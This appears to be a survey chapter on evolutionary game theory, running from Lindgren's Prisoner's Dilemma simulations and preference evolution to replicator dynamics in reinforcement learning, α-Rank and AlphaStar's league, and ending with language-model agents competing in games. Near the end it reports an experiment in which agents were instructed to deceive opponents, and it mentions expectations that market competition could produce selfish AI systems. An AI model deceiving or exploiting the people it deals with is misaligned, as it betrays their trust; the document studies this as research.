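Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma let strategies become more complex. Each strategy was a list of replies, one for every history a player could remember. A player that remembers one move needs two replies, which allows four strategies. A memory of three moves allows 256, and a memory of five allows more than four billion. A mutation could change one reply, or it could copy the whole list and lengthen the memory by one move. Copying did not change behaviour at first, since both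 halves gave the same replies, but later mutations could make them differ. Long stable periods ended suddenly when new strategies took over. Lindgren did not have to write down the winners in advance, but strategies of any memory length could only cooperate or defect, and could not leave a partner or propose a contract.

People also design new strategies on purpose, while mutations are random. A designed strategy can still spread because it succeeds, just as an accidental one can. Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, accepts that Darwinian principles probably apply to culture despite human foresight and intention. But design can reduce how much selection explains. Martins (2015), in *Veblen, Sen, and the Formalization of Evolutionary Theory*, follows the economist Tony Lawson in requiring that the source of variety in a Darwinian model be at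 least partly independent of the process that selects among the variants.

Suppose a shop could arrange its prices in 1,000 ways, only one of which works. Finding it by trying them at random takes about 500 attempts on average. A designer who can rule out 990 of the failures in advance needs five or six. Market selection still picks the winner from the remaining ten, but the designer's reasoning has done most of the narrowing. If the designer could identify the winner before trying anything, selection would play no part.

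Bagg also argues that a biologist who finds that selection did not favour a trait can usually attribute its persistence to chance, whereas a historian who finds the same of a custom still has to explain why people took it up. Partly for this reason, Bagg doubts that a Darwinian approach would change much of what social scientists do. Selection explains the most where variants arise with little regard to their success, as in genes and perhaps in habits that people copy carelessly.

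### Games that people rarely play

In the Hawk–Dove population, the share of Hawks took about 3.9 units of time to rise from 10% to 30%. If the contest were a thousand times rarer, and so contributed a thousandth as much to fitness, the same rise would take about 3,900 units, and if the contest happened only once, selection would have no time to change the share of Hawks.

Larry Samuelson, who did much to develop evolutionary game theory in economics, has admitted that we can learn little from it about games that people play only rarely. Those games include many of the situations that made classical game theory attractive, such as a nuclear crisis or the sale of a company.

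One reply is that people rarely treat a new game as entirely new. They apply a rule that has worked in games that seem similar, and selection may have shaped that rule. Collins's *Trivers on biology in economics* gives the example of the ultimatum game, in which many people refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again. Humans lived for much of their history in small bands, where such encounters would have been rare. Refusing might express an innate sense of fairness or a habit that helped people in repeated dealings. Collins warns against taking this argument too far.

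A hypothetical example shows how such a habit could last. Suppose that refusing a low offer costs a responder 1 and, in repeated dealings, raises each of the next two offers by 1. Refusing then gains 1 overall in a repeated dealing and loses 1 in a one-off. If nine dealings in ten are repeated, someone who always refuses does better than someone who always accepts by an average of 0.8 per dealing. Someone who could tell the two kinds of dealing apart without effort would do better by 0.9. Telling them apart is therefore worth only 0.1 per dealing, and if the attention it takes reduces the payoff by more than that, always refusing does better.

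Samuelson built this idea into a model in *Analogies, Adaptation, and Anomalies* (2001), where players must divide a limited capacity for reasoning among several kinds of bargaining. They may use one rule for all of them, even though it is a mistake in some.

The reply extends the theory to rare games only if the modeller knows which familiar game people will think of. Two governments in a crisis might see it as a bargain, a duel or a test of whether an ally can be trusted, and each comparison suggests a different rule. The payoff table doesn't determine which comparison they make, since people can connect the same table with different experiences when it is described differently.

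### Sugden's criticism of the biological turn

Robert Sugden complained in *The evolutionary turn in game theory* (2001) that economists had changed less than they claimed. They no longer assumed that players reason their way to an equilibrium, but they kept most of the older theory's concepts and still deduced behaviour from assumptions instead of finding out how people learn. Martins describes this as a complaint about models that do not go beyond the basic tenets of standard game theory.

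Grüne-Yanoff cites Sugden's observation that nobody protested when an evolutionary explanation replaced the conditions on what players must know, and suggests that this was because economists could keep using the same formal results. If they had adopted a theory that took evidence about learning seriously, they would probably have had to give up some of those results.

Sugden had avoided one difficulty in his 1986 book by keeping utility separate from fitness. Biologists can compare how many offspring two animals have, but utility in classical game theory has no common scale, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices. If a stag hunter has a utility of 4 and a hare hunter has a utility of 3, it doesn't follow that the stag hunter is doing better. The replicator equation depends on such comparisons, since it measures a strategy's payoff against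 the population's average. In Sugden's version, people compare only the utilities they themselves expect from each option.

According to Grüne-Yanoff, Binmore argued that people with inconsistent preferences are at a disadvantage, and that evolution selects against memes that inhibit their own replication. But a meme spreads when people copy it, which they may do even if it makes them worse off. A fashionable diet, for example, can gain followers before its effects are known.

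Sugden's account of conventions relies on people learning from experience, but people can draw different lessons from the same experience. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. On three earlier occasions the driver from the north went first, and each time that driver was also in the larger vehicle. Now a car arrives from the north and a lorry from the south. The earlier meetings support both "north goes first" and "larger goes first", which now conflict. The convention that emerges depends on which pattern people notice, and a model that begins with a list of two strategies, "go" and "wait", leaves this out.

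Evolutionary theorists have a partial answer in Weibull's models of imitation, which Martins discusses. Researchers could in principle measure the models' two components, which are how often people reconsider a strategy and how likely they are to switch to each alternative.

Martins doubts that these quantities are stable. He follows the economist Thorstein Veblen, who thought that human instincts interfere with one another so much that nobody can isolate the effect of each. Martins allows that conflicting motives could still produce steady averages, so settling the dispute would require collecting data. Sugden's criticism applies most strongly to models that use the replicator equation for people without specifying whom those people copy or why.

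### Acts that change what others do

Individuals in a standard population model don't consider how their own conduct will affect the population, but a person in a pair often should consider how it will affect the other. Suppose two people hunt together every day with the stag hunt's payoffs. Both have been hunting hare, and the first always does what the second did the day before. If the second switches to stag, the second earns 0 instead of 3 on the first day and 4 instead of 3 on every day after that, which makes up the loss after three more days and is a gain from then on.

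Now suppose the same person hunts with a random member of a population of 1,000 each day. They will hunt again with a partner they have taught only about one day in a thousand, so nearly all the benefit of the teaching goes to other people. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, Robalino and Robson (2014) compare such teaching to a public good, which everyone enjoys and nobody has a reason to provide. Ignoring one's influence on others is therefore sensible in a large, well-mixed population but a mistake in small groups. Robalino and Robson report that Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong fitted data better with a model of learning that allowed some players to teach others.

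It can also be a mistake when people act together. In the earlier game of As and Bs, B is an ESS, but As do better once they make up more than a third of the population. A political party that foresees this threshold can persuade 40% of the population to switch to A on the same day, and the rest then have a reason to follow.

Akihiko Matsui and Kiminori Matsuyama added foresight to the population model in 1995. In their model, people can change strategy only at random moments, and they correctly foresee how the population will change. Suppose everyone hunts hare but expects all the others to switch to stag at their first opportunity. Until the first person to switch gets another chance, half the population hunts stag on average. Stag would therefore earn that person 2, and hare would earn 3, so nobody switches.

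When everyone starts out hunting stag, the same calculation favours switching to hare. If everyone expects the others to switch, a person who keeps hunting stag earns 2 on average, and one who switches earns 3. The expectation then comes true, provided that people don't discount the future too heavily. As in the models of rare mistakes, the population can move from stag to hare more easily than back. Foresight doesn't help these hunters reach the better equilibrium, because they can predict each other's behaviour but can't make agreements.

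### Preferences that evolve

Defenders of the population model can also reply that the ability to reason is inherited, so selection can act on how individuals choose instead of on what they do.

In 2001 Robson suggested why selection might give an animal preferences. An animal that encounters ten kinds of food may face 45 choices between two of them. It could inherit 45 responses, or a ranking of the ten. If its preferences also have strengths, it can deal with a gamble over these foods that neither it nor its ancestors ever faced, whereas an inherited response works only in the situations that shaped it.

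Güth and Yaari applied the same idea to games. In their model, a preference that did not match a player's fitness could spread because the other player saw it and adjusted to it.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied how the evolution of preferences depends on whether people can see one another's preferences. They allowed any preferences to arise, including complete indifference. Suppose everyone in a stag hunt hunts hare, except for a few mutants who are willing to hunt stag with one another and hare with everyone else. If people can see one another's preferences, the mutants earn 3 with the others and 4 together, so they spread. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved that when preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if both players used it.

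If preferences are hidden, mutants cannot tell whom they are hunting with, and one who tries stag nearly always earns nothing. The classical prediction then holds again. A stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are fitness, and every strict equilibrium is stable, including the one where everyone hunts hare.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference more sharply. With Axelrod's payoffs and visible preferences, people who like to cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else earn 3 from one another, while a defector earns 1 from them. Cooperation can therefore last even though defection is the dominant strategy in fitness. If preferences are hidden, a defector earns 5 from each of them and cooperation collapses. Most real cases lie between these extremes. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that their results for pure strategies mostly hold when preferences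 are almost always visible or almost always hidden, except that even a tiny chance of seeing them can upset an inefficient strict equilibrium.

A visible preference is worth faking because a defector who looks like a cooperator earns 5, while a cooperator earns 3. Maynard Smith and Price raised the same problem about animals that fake a rage. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences and found that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under some further assumptions, an efficient outcome such as mutual cooperation is stable if and only if a player's gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

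Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that selection can favour something like morality even when nobody can see anyone else's preferences, if similar people tend to meet. In their model, a person gives weight κ to the payoff they would get if the other person acted as they do, and weight 1 − κ to the payoff they actually get. A person with κ = 0 is purely selfish, while one with κ = 1 considers only what would happen if everyone acted the same way, which resembles Kant's test for a moral rule.

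In a game where helping takes 1 from the helper's payoff and adds 3 to the partner's, each person gets 2 if both help and nothing if neither does. A partly moral person gives weight 1 − κ to the loss of 1 from helping and weight κ to the gain of 2 from both helping rather than neither, and so prefers to help when κ is above one third. The same threshold applies to r, the tendency to meet one's own type, for selection to favour helpers. Alger and Weibull proved more generally that when preferences are hidden, selection favours people whose κ equals r over any others who would behave differently.

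These preferences differ from altruism. An altruist who knows that their partner is hunting hare has no reason to hunt stag, because the partner earns 3 either way. A person whose κ is above three quarters hunts stag anyway, because both would earn more if both hunted stag. Likewise, a few stag hunters among hare hunters can spread only when r is above three quarters, since they earn 4r and the others earn 3.

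In these models people inherit only their preferences, and the modeller assumes that when two people meet they play an equilibrium given those preferences. The models therefore explain the players' goals through evolution, but not how the players come to hold correct beliefs. The usual defence of the assumption is that behaviour adjusts much faster than preferences, so people reach an equilibrium before the preferences change noticeably. However, some populations never settle into an equilibrium, and in games with several equilibria the modeller still has to say which one people reach.

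### Reasoning that evolves

Other models let the ability to predict opponents evolve. Economists often rank this ability in levels. In the simplest version, as Georganas, Healy and Weber explain, level 0 players choose at random, and players at each higher level play the best reply to the level below. In one game, each member of a large group chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level 0 players average 50, so level 1 players choose 33 and level 2 players choose 22. Models based on these levels have described behaviour well in several experiments where people play a game once.

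Dale Stahl found in 1993 that selection often doesn't favour the highest level of reasoning. In the guessing game, repeated reasoning leads to 0. If everyone ends up choosing 0, a person born to choose it does as well as one who worked it out, and better if working it out takes any effort. Stahl showed that players who do no reasoning but happen to have the right strategy survive in a wide variety of plausible circumstances. Robalino and Robson report that in Mohlin's 2012 model, which allows for several games and for learning, lower levels still coexist with higher ones in the long run.

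Being able to reason can even be a disadvantage. In 1995 Abhijit Banerjee and Weibull studied populations in which optimisers, who choose a best reply, meet players programmed to play one strategy. Optimisers need not take over even if they can recognise the programmed players, as the Hawk–Dove game shows. An optimiser who recognises a Hawk retreats and earns 0, while the Hawk earns 2. Suppose two optimisers who meet use the equilibrium mixture and earn 2/3 each. If h is the share of Hawks, a Hawk earns 2 − 4h on average and an optimiser earns (2/3)(1 − h). The two are equal when 40% of the population are Hawks, and everyone then earns 0.4 on average. The Hawks survive because optimisers know that they will not back down, and so retreat.

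In all these cases the game stays the same, so a fixed strategy can remain the right one forever. Robalino and Robson let the game change. In the simplest version of their model, a first mover chooses left or right, and a second mover, who sees the choice, then picks one of two outcomes. Each position has a large population, and people meet at random. The outcomes come from a pool to which new ones keep being added at random. People know their own payoff from each outcome but not anyone else's.

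Suppose that left gives the first mover either 1.9 or 1.2, and right gives either 1.6 or 1.4, depending on the second mover's choice. Left is better only if the second mover would then pick the outcome worth 1.9 to the first, which has a probability of one half if the payoffs are drawn independently. A *naive* player looks only at their own payoffs in an unfamiliar game, so they must follow some fixed rule here and will be wrong half the time. A *sophisticated* player remembers which outcomes second movers have chosen over others, and so can often predict the choice even in a game that has never come up before.

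The sophisticated player's advantage grows with the pool of outcomes because the number of possible games rises much faster than the number of preferences. With 100 outcomes, there are 100 million ways to assign them to the game's four end points, but only 4,950 pairs of outcomes, and hence 4,950 preferences of second movers to learn. If people play 10,000 games before the next outcome arrives, and the number of games played between arrivals has grown in proportion to the square of the pool's size, they have met at most 1% of the possible games. A naive player therefore still faces a new game almost every time, while a sophisticated one can have learned nearly all of the second movers' preferences.

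Robalino and Robson proved that the sophisticated players who use this knowledge to make the backward-induction choice eventually take over every position except the last, where nobody needs to predict anything. This holds even if sophistication slightly lowers their payoff in every game. Stahl's lucky players no longer survive, because no fixed response to one's own payoffs stays right as new games arrive. Some response would have been right throughout any particular sequence of games, but a player would have to know the future to choose it in advance.

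The result depends on how often new outcomes appear. If they arrive so fast that the number of games played between arrivals grows more slowly than the pool of outcomes, even sophisticated players cannot learn enough. If they arrive so slowly that this number grows faster than the cube of the pool, naive players meet mostly familiar games, and the fitness lost by being sophisticated may give them the advantage. The rate in the 100-outcome version above lies between these limits. Robalino and Robson connect the result with the suggestion that human intelligence increased when our ancestors moved from the trees to the more changeable savannah.

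Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of “Theory of Mind”*, combined the theory with experiments on people. The participants played a two-stage game with two choices at each point. They learned their opponents' preferences, but there was no such evidence that they learned whole games. Their behaviour correlated with their answers to two questionnaires that psychologists use to look for signs of autism. The results support the assumption that people learn about one another as the model describes, although they can't show that selection produced the ability for the reason the model gives.

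The sophisticated players bring back some of the choice that the population model removed. They can choose well in a game they have never played, which answers the objection about one-off encounters better than an appeal to analogy does. They also learn what others want by watching a large population, much as the car salesman learned how customers bargain. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems simply required players to have this knowledge.

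But Robalino and Robson remark that it makes no difference to the model whether these players think at all, as long as their choices depend on the record in the right way. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth observed that a vervet monkey on the losing side of a fight sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and the others scatter. The monkey may understand that the others fear leopards, as a sophisticated player would, or it may once have made the call by accident and repeated it because it worked, as a naive player would. Its behavior on that occasion would be the same either way.

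These players also don't invent anything or look far ahead. The winning rule was on the modeller's list from the start, so the model explains why strategic reasoning would spread once it existed, but not how it arose. Because there is a large population in each position, players who carry the rule have no reason to consider how their choices will affect later games. They can work out what to do from the others' preferences only because the players move one after another and each sees what the others did. In the stag hunt, where both choose at once, two people who know each other's preferences perfectly still have to guess whether the other will hunt stag.

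## Learning algorithms and trained policies as evolving populations

Robalino and Robson's sophisticated players learn by watching a large population. A single learning program can itself behave like a population, with its probabilities of choosing different actions corresponding to the shares of different strategies. This happens in *reinforcement learning*, where a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions. A policy is a strategy in the sense used so far, so researchers also apply the theory to groups of programs, treating each trained policy as one strategy in a population.

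### A learner's probabilities as population shares

Cross learning, named after John Cross, is one of the simplest learning rules. The learner plays action i with probability xᵢ, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. After playing i and receiving reward r, it raises xᵢ by αr(1 − xᵢ) and lowers the probability xⱼ of every other action j by αrxⱼ, where α is the step size. The learner doesn't need to know anything about the game, or even that it has an opponent.

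Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that this rule leads to the replicator equation. Let πᵢ be the average reward from action i against the opponent's present behaviour. With probability xᵢ the learner plays i, and xᵢ then rises by απᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ it plays another action j, and xᵢ then falls by απⱼxᵢ on average. The average change in xᵢ over a round is therefore

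xᵢ × απᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σ xⱼ × απⱼxᵢ = αxᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

where the sum runs over the other actions and π̄ is the learner's average reward. Apart from α, the right-hand side is the replicator equation. In a breeding population the factor xᵢ appears because more carriers leave more copies. Here it appears because the learner reinforces an action only when it plays it.

For example, suppose two learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs divided by 5. Each cooperates half the time, and α is 0.1. One round changes a learner's probability of cooperating as follows:

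| What happens | Learner's reward | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| Only this learner cooperates | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only this learner defects | 1 | 0.45 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.49 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the new probability averages 0.4925, a fall of 0.0075. The formula gives the same change, 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.45).

Individual rounds differ from the average by random amounts of order α. One unit of time in the equation corresponds to 1/α rounds, over which these errors add up to about √α, so they vanish as the steps shrink. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the theorem only for fixed, finite stretches of time, over which the learner's path approaches the solution of the replicator equation. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) uses this result as a model for a learning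 algorithm based on innovative dynamics.

Two learners correspond to two separate populations. In Hawk–Dove, two Cross learners with small steps therefore usually end up as two populations do, with one always playing Hawk and the other always playing Dove.

*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) notes that several other learning schemes also lead to the replicator equation. One is the Hedge algorithm, which *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) uses as a benchmark. The learner totals what each action would have earned so far and plays each action with probability proportional to e raised to a multiple of its total. The ratio of two actions' probabilities then grows at a rate proportional to the difference between their payoffs, the property Akin used to show that dominated strategies die out.

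### Exploration as mutation

*Q-learning* keeps an estimate of each action's worth, called its Q-value, and moves the estimate a little towards each new reward. With *softmax* choice, the learner plays action i with probability proportional to e^(Qᵢ/T). The temperature T determines how often the learner explores by playing actions that look worse. Softmax choice is Blume's log-linear rule with estimated payoffs in place of known ones.

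Suppose every estimate moves towards its action's current payoff at the rate πᵢ − Qᵢ. The logarithm of xᵢ/xⱼ is (Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/T, so it changes at the rate (πᵢ − πⱼ)/T − ln(xᵢ/xⱼ). The payoff difference acts as in the replicator equation, while the logarithm pulls the two probabilities back towards equality. For a single action this gives

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ/T)(πᵢ − π̄) − xᵢ(ln xᵢ − Σ xⱼ ln xⱼ)

where the sum now runs over all actions. Karl Tuyls and colleagues published this equation in 2003. Garrido-Merchán describes its two parts as selection and mutation, with the temperature setting the balance between them.

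The learner stops changing when xᵢ/xⱼ equals e^((πᵢ − πⱼ)/T) for every pair of actions. Economists call this a *quantal response equilibrium* and use it to model people who make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose them more payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's original payoffs and T = 1, both learners cooperate 22.7% of the time at this equilibrium, although cooperation is dominated. At T = 0.3 they cooperate about 3% of the time, and the rate approaches zero as T does.

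Exploration can also stop cycles. When a learner plays Rock–Scissors–Paper against itself without exploration, the product of its three probabilities stays constant. The exploration term makes this product rise until the three probabilities are equal. According to Garrido-Merchán, the same effect helps explain how DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, works. DeepNash's training pulls the policy towards a slowly moving anchor policy rather than towards equal probabilities, so it can approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends the analysis to games in which actions also change the environment.

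### Where learners depart from the equation

The replicator equation can mispredict the outcome when learning steps are not small. Suppose two Cross learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate 99% of the time and the step size α is 0.1. Every round of mutual cooperation cuts each learner's probability of defecting by 6%. Over all future rounds, these shrinking probabilities add up to about 0.17 per learner, so there is a 72% chance that neither ever defects again, although the equation predicts that defection will take over. With α = 0.001, the chance that neither defects again is less than one in a hundred trillion, and the prediction is reliable over any reasonable period.

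Finite steps also make learners drift outwards in Rock–Scissors–Paper, as populations with separate generations do. In one calculation that Garrido-Merchán reports, a player's probability of Rock goes from 0.4 to 0.138. The drift is easy to miss because a learner playing itself earns zero on average whatever its probabilities are, so a plot of its reward is flat, which engineers usually take as a sign that learning has finished. Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring *exploitability* instead, which is the amount a best reply could gain against the current policy. For example, a policy of 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors loses 0.3 a round on average to an opponent that always plays Paper.

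The Q-learning equation assumes that the learner revises all its estimates at the same speed, but the original algorithm revises only the estimate for the action it has just played. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) shows how much this matters when pairs of Q-learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The learners had T = 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward counted for 0.8 as much as the same reward one round earlier. From starting cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the equation predicts that both learners will fall to 0.227 within a few hundred rounds. In the reported run, they instead appeared to settle on mutual cooperation for about two million rounds. Cooperation then broke down, and the two policies eventually began to oscillate without end.

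At this discount factor, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, while defecting once and then cooperating forever would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. But a learner that almost never defects almost never updates its estimate for defection, so the estimate stays far too low. Goll and colleagues found that plain Q-learning has the same rest point as the equation, but at T = 1 this point becomes unstable once the discount factor exceeds about 0.75. Someone who stopped such an experiment after a million rounds would wrongly conclude that the programs had learned to cooperate.

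Michael Kaisers and Tuyls had identified the mismatch in 2010 and changed the algorithm to fit the equation. Their *frequency-adjusted* Q-learning takes larger steps for actions the learner rarely plays. The equation also describes learners that keep their policy fixed for a thousand or more rounds before each update.

Many large systems use *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in whatever direction raises its expected reward. Hennes and colleagues showed that, with softmax choice, each action's update is multiplied by the action's probability, a factor that the replicator equation's update lacks. With two actions, one of which has probability x, the probabilities change at 2x(1 − x) times the replicator rate. If an action with a probability of 1% starts to earn 1 more than the alternative, its probability reaches one half after 4.6 units of time under the replicator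 equation and after 54 under the policy gradient.

In one of their tests, a learner had to match an opponent's coin or take a useless third option, forfeiting. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time tails became the right choice, the policy gradient learner had nearly stopped playing it. Its total reward fell short of the best fixed choice by an amount that grew in proportion to the length of the game, while Hedge's shortfall stayed constant. Hennes and colleagues removed the extra factor by changing one line of the algorithm, and the new version learned faster than the policy gradient in small poker games.

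Neural networks cause a different problem because they use the same parameters in many situations, while the replicator equation treats the actions in each situation separately. Suppose a network gives action A the same score in two situations. In one, which arises nine times in ten, A earns 1 more than the alternative. In the other, A earns 3 less. A therefore earns 0.6 more on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3), so training makes it more likely in both situations, even though the alternative strictly dominates it in the rarer one. Similarly, a gene that affects two traits can spread a harmful one if the other is beneficial enough.

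### Payoff tables filled in by simulation

When the members of the population are whole policies, the modeller usually can't work out the payoffs from the rules of the game. Researchers instead have the policies play one another and record the results in a payoff table, called an *empirical game*. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) illustrates the method with three bidders competing for three items in successive auctions. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, of what the next item would add to the value of the items it has already won. The payoffs are the average profits from 10,000 simulations of each of the ten possible combinations of fractions.

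When all three bidders offer 0.7, each earns 22.0, and one who switched to 0.5 would earn 29.9. When all offer 0.3, each earns 51.5, and one who switched would earn 44.2 or 28.9, so offering 0.3 is evolutionarily stable among these strategies. A rare 0.3 bidder in a population of 0.5 bidders earns 36.9 to their 36.8, so it could invade, but the difference is small enough that it could be sampling error.

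Wellman and colleagues also warn that the simulator may simplify the real game, and that the table usually includes only some of the possible strategies. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a method that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, addresses the missing strategies. PSRO solves the current table, for example by finding an equilibrium, trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that solution, adds the policy to the table, and repeats the process. Wellman and colleagues describe it as one of the most popular approaches today. It can discover strategies that nobody listed, but only those that the training method can find.

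### Three policies with no best one

Suppose a training run has produced three policies, and simulation gives these win rates for the policy named on the left:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| **B** | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| **C** | 60% | 30% | 50% |

A training run saves three policies, A, B and C. In most games A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Against the other two, A wins 60% of its games on average, and B and C each win 45%, so A seems to be the best. If the run had also saved two near-copies of C, A's average would fall to 50% and B's would rise to 57.5%, which would put B ahead of A although no policy plays any differently.

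The only equilibrium is a mixture of one third A, one sixth B and one half C. C has the largest share although it tied for the lowest average, because it beats A, which would otherwise be the strongest. Under the replicator equation, a population containing all three policies circles around this mixture without settling.

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, proposed ranking policies by how long an evolving population would use each one. They objected to ranking by Nash equilibrium because an equilibrium can be hard to compute, a game can have several, and a population need not reach any of them. In the simplest version of their model, everyone in a population of m individuals carries the same policy until a rare mutant appears with another. Individuals then compare payoffs and copy one another, and the mutant policy either takes over or disappears before the next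 mutation. If it earns d more than the incumbent policy, it takes over with probability

(1 − e^(−αd))/(1 − e^(−αmd))

where α measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. If the two earn the same, the probability is 1/m. A policy's score is the fraction of time that the population carries it in the long run, a measure closely related to stochastic stability.

Suppose m is 50 and α is 1. When A meets B, A earns 0.8 and B earns 0.2, so d is 0.6 and an A mutant takes over a population of Bs with probability 0.45. A B mutant takes over a population of Cs with probability 0.33, and a C mutant takes over a population of As with probability 0.18. Mutants that lose to the incumbents almost never take over. The population therefore moves from A to C to B and back to A, and stays longest at A. The scores are 51% for A, 28% for C and 21% for B. As α increases, all three scores approach one third,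 because the takeover probabilities then depend only on which policy wins, not on its margin.

A ranks first by average win rate and by α-Rank with weak selection, C has the largest share in the equilibrium, and α-Rank with strong selection produces a three-way tie. Which policy is best depends on the opponents. The average measures success against a particular set of opponents, the equilibrium is the mixture that is hardest to exploit, and α-Rank describes a population whose members copy successful policies.

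Omidshafiei and colleagues applied α-Rank to versions of the Go program AlphaGo and to agents for poker and simulated football. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) also uses it. Garrido-Merchán suggests running α-Rank on versions of a policy saved during training. A ranking concentrated on one version would mean that training had made steady progress. If the ranking were uniform, the versions would either beat one another in a cycle or all be equally good, and their win rates would show which. The test needs strong selection, since at α = 1 the cycle above gives uneven scores.

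### AlphaStar's league

In a cyclic game, a learner that trains only against its latest version can go round in circles. If its current policy is A, it learns to play like C, then like B, and then like A again. DeepMind designed the training of AlphaStar, its program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, to prevent this. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes a league with three kinds of agent:

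- *Main agents* train against themselves and all past players in the league.
- *Main exploiters* train only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- *League exploiters* train against all past players.

From time to time each agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. Exploiters can then restart from their initial policy, which they learned from human games. The resulting program ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

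The league preserves variety that selection might remove. A frozen player stays in it however often it loses, and a main exploiter can be useful even if it beats only the main agents. This is closer to Hofbauer and Sigmund's version of the replicator equation, which adds a small, steady inflow of every strategy, than to the replicator equation itself.

Garrido-Merchán writes that the purpose of a league is to reach an evolutionarily stable pool of policies, one that no single new policy can invade. In a two-player zero-sum game, however, a mixed pool cannot be an ESS, for the same reason that equal shares are not one in ordinary Rock–Scissors–Paper. Only a single policy that beats every other can be an ESS, and a game with such a policy has little need for a league. The most that a varied league can achieve in a zero-sum game is a mixture against which no newcomer gains on average.

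*Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* treats 888 agents from AlphaStar's league as one empirical game, with a payoff table covering nearly 394,000 pairings. The table describes frozen policies, but an agent in training changes with every update. If policy A trains until it beats policy C, it becomes a new policy, D, whose results against other policies may also differ from A's. D's payoffs are not in the table, so researchers have to measure D against every other policy. The table can show which existing policies would spread by copying, but not which policy training will produce next.

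Gradient updates, unlike random mutations, are calculated to improve the policy, so they do not meet Lawson's condition that variation in a Darwinian model should be at least partly independent of selection. In the league as KDnuggets describes it, agents do not multiply by winning, and all the improvement comes from changes within agents. *Population-based training* is closer to the evolutionary model because weaker learners periodically copy the parameters of stronger ones. The copies still change through gradient updates, so the replicator equation describes only the copying.

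## Selection among AI agents and AI products

In population-based training, engineers write the rule by which weaker learners copy stronger ones. AI systems in use also compete for customers, contracts and computing time, and people tend to drop those that do badly and adopt those that do well. Some authors expect this competition to produce selfish systems. Whether it counts as selection depends on which traits pass from one system to the next and on who does the copying.

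Researchers have started to apply selection to agents built on *language models*, programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to written instructions called *prompts*.

### Letting strategies compete

Language models that choose one move at a time can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. In the next three experiments, the model instead describes a strategy in words and then writes a program that plays it.

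*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes games in which each program can read its opponent's code before playing. The researchers gave agents built on the model Kimi K2 one of three goals: to maximise their payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped. Over ten rounds, each agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. In both the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins, the deceptive agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The researchers also applied the replicator dynamics to a population that began with all three types. They report that this population reached approximate *program equilibria*, in which no player gains by submitting a different program. Deception may do worse in these games than in a market because the intended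 victim can read the code, whereas customers can rarely inspect an AI product that closely.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a Moran process, in which at each step a copy of one individual replaces a random member of the population. Successful individuals are more likely to be copied. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, under three styles of prompt. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a strategy with that attitude for each match of 1,000 rounds. Each population had 12 agents, and each condition had 500 runs.

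When the population began with four agents of each attitude, the cooperative ones took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral ones in the other two. The aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, although chance alone would give them 33%. The average payoffs per round for GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies, under the plainest prompt, show why:

| | Meets an aggressive agent | Meets a cooperative agent |
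|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive agent** | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| **Cooperative agent** | 1.07 | 3.00 |

The cooperative strategies retaliated against aggressive opponents, cooperating with them in fewer than 3% of moves. As a result, an aggressive agent among cooperators earned about a third of what the cooperators earned from one another.

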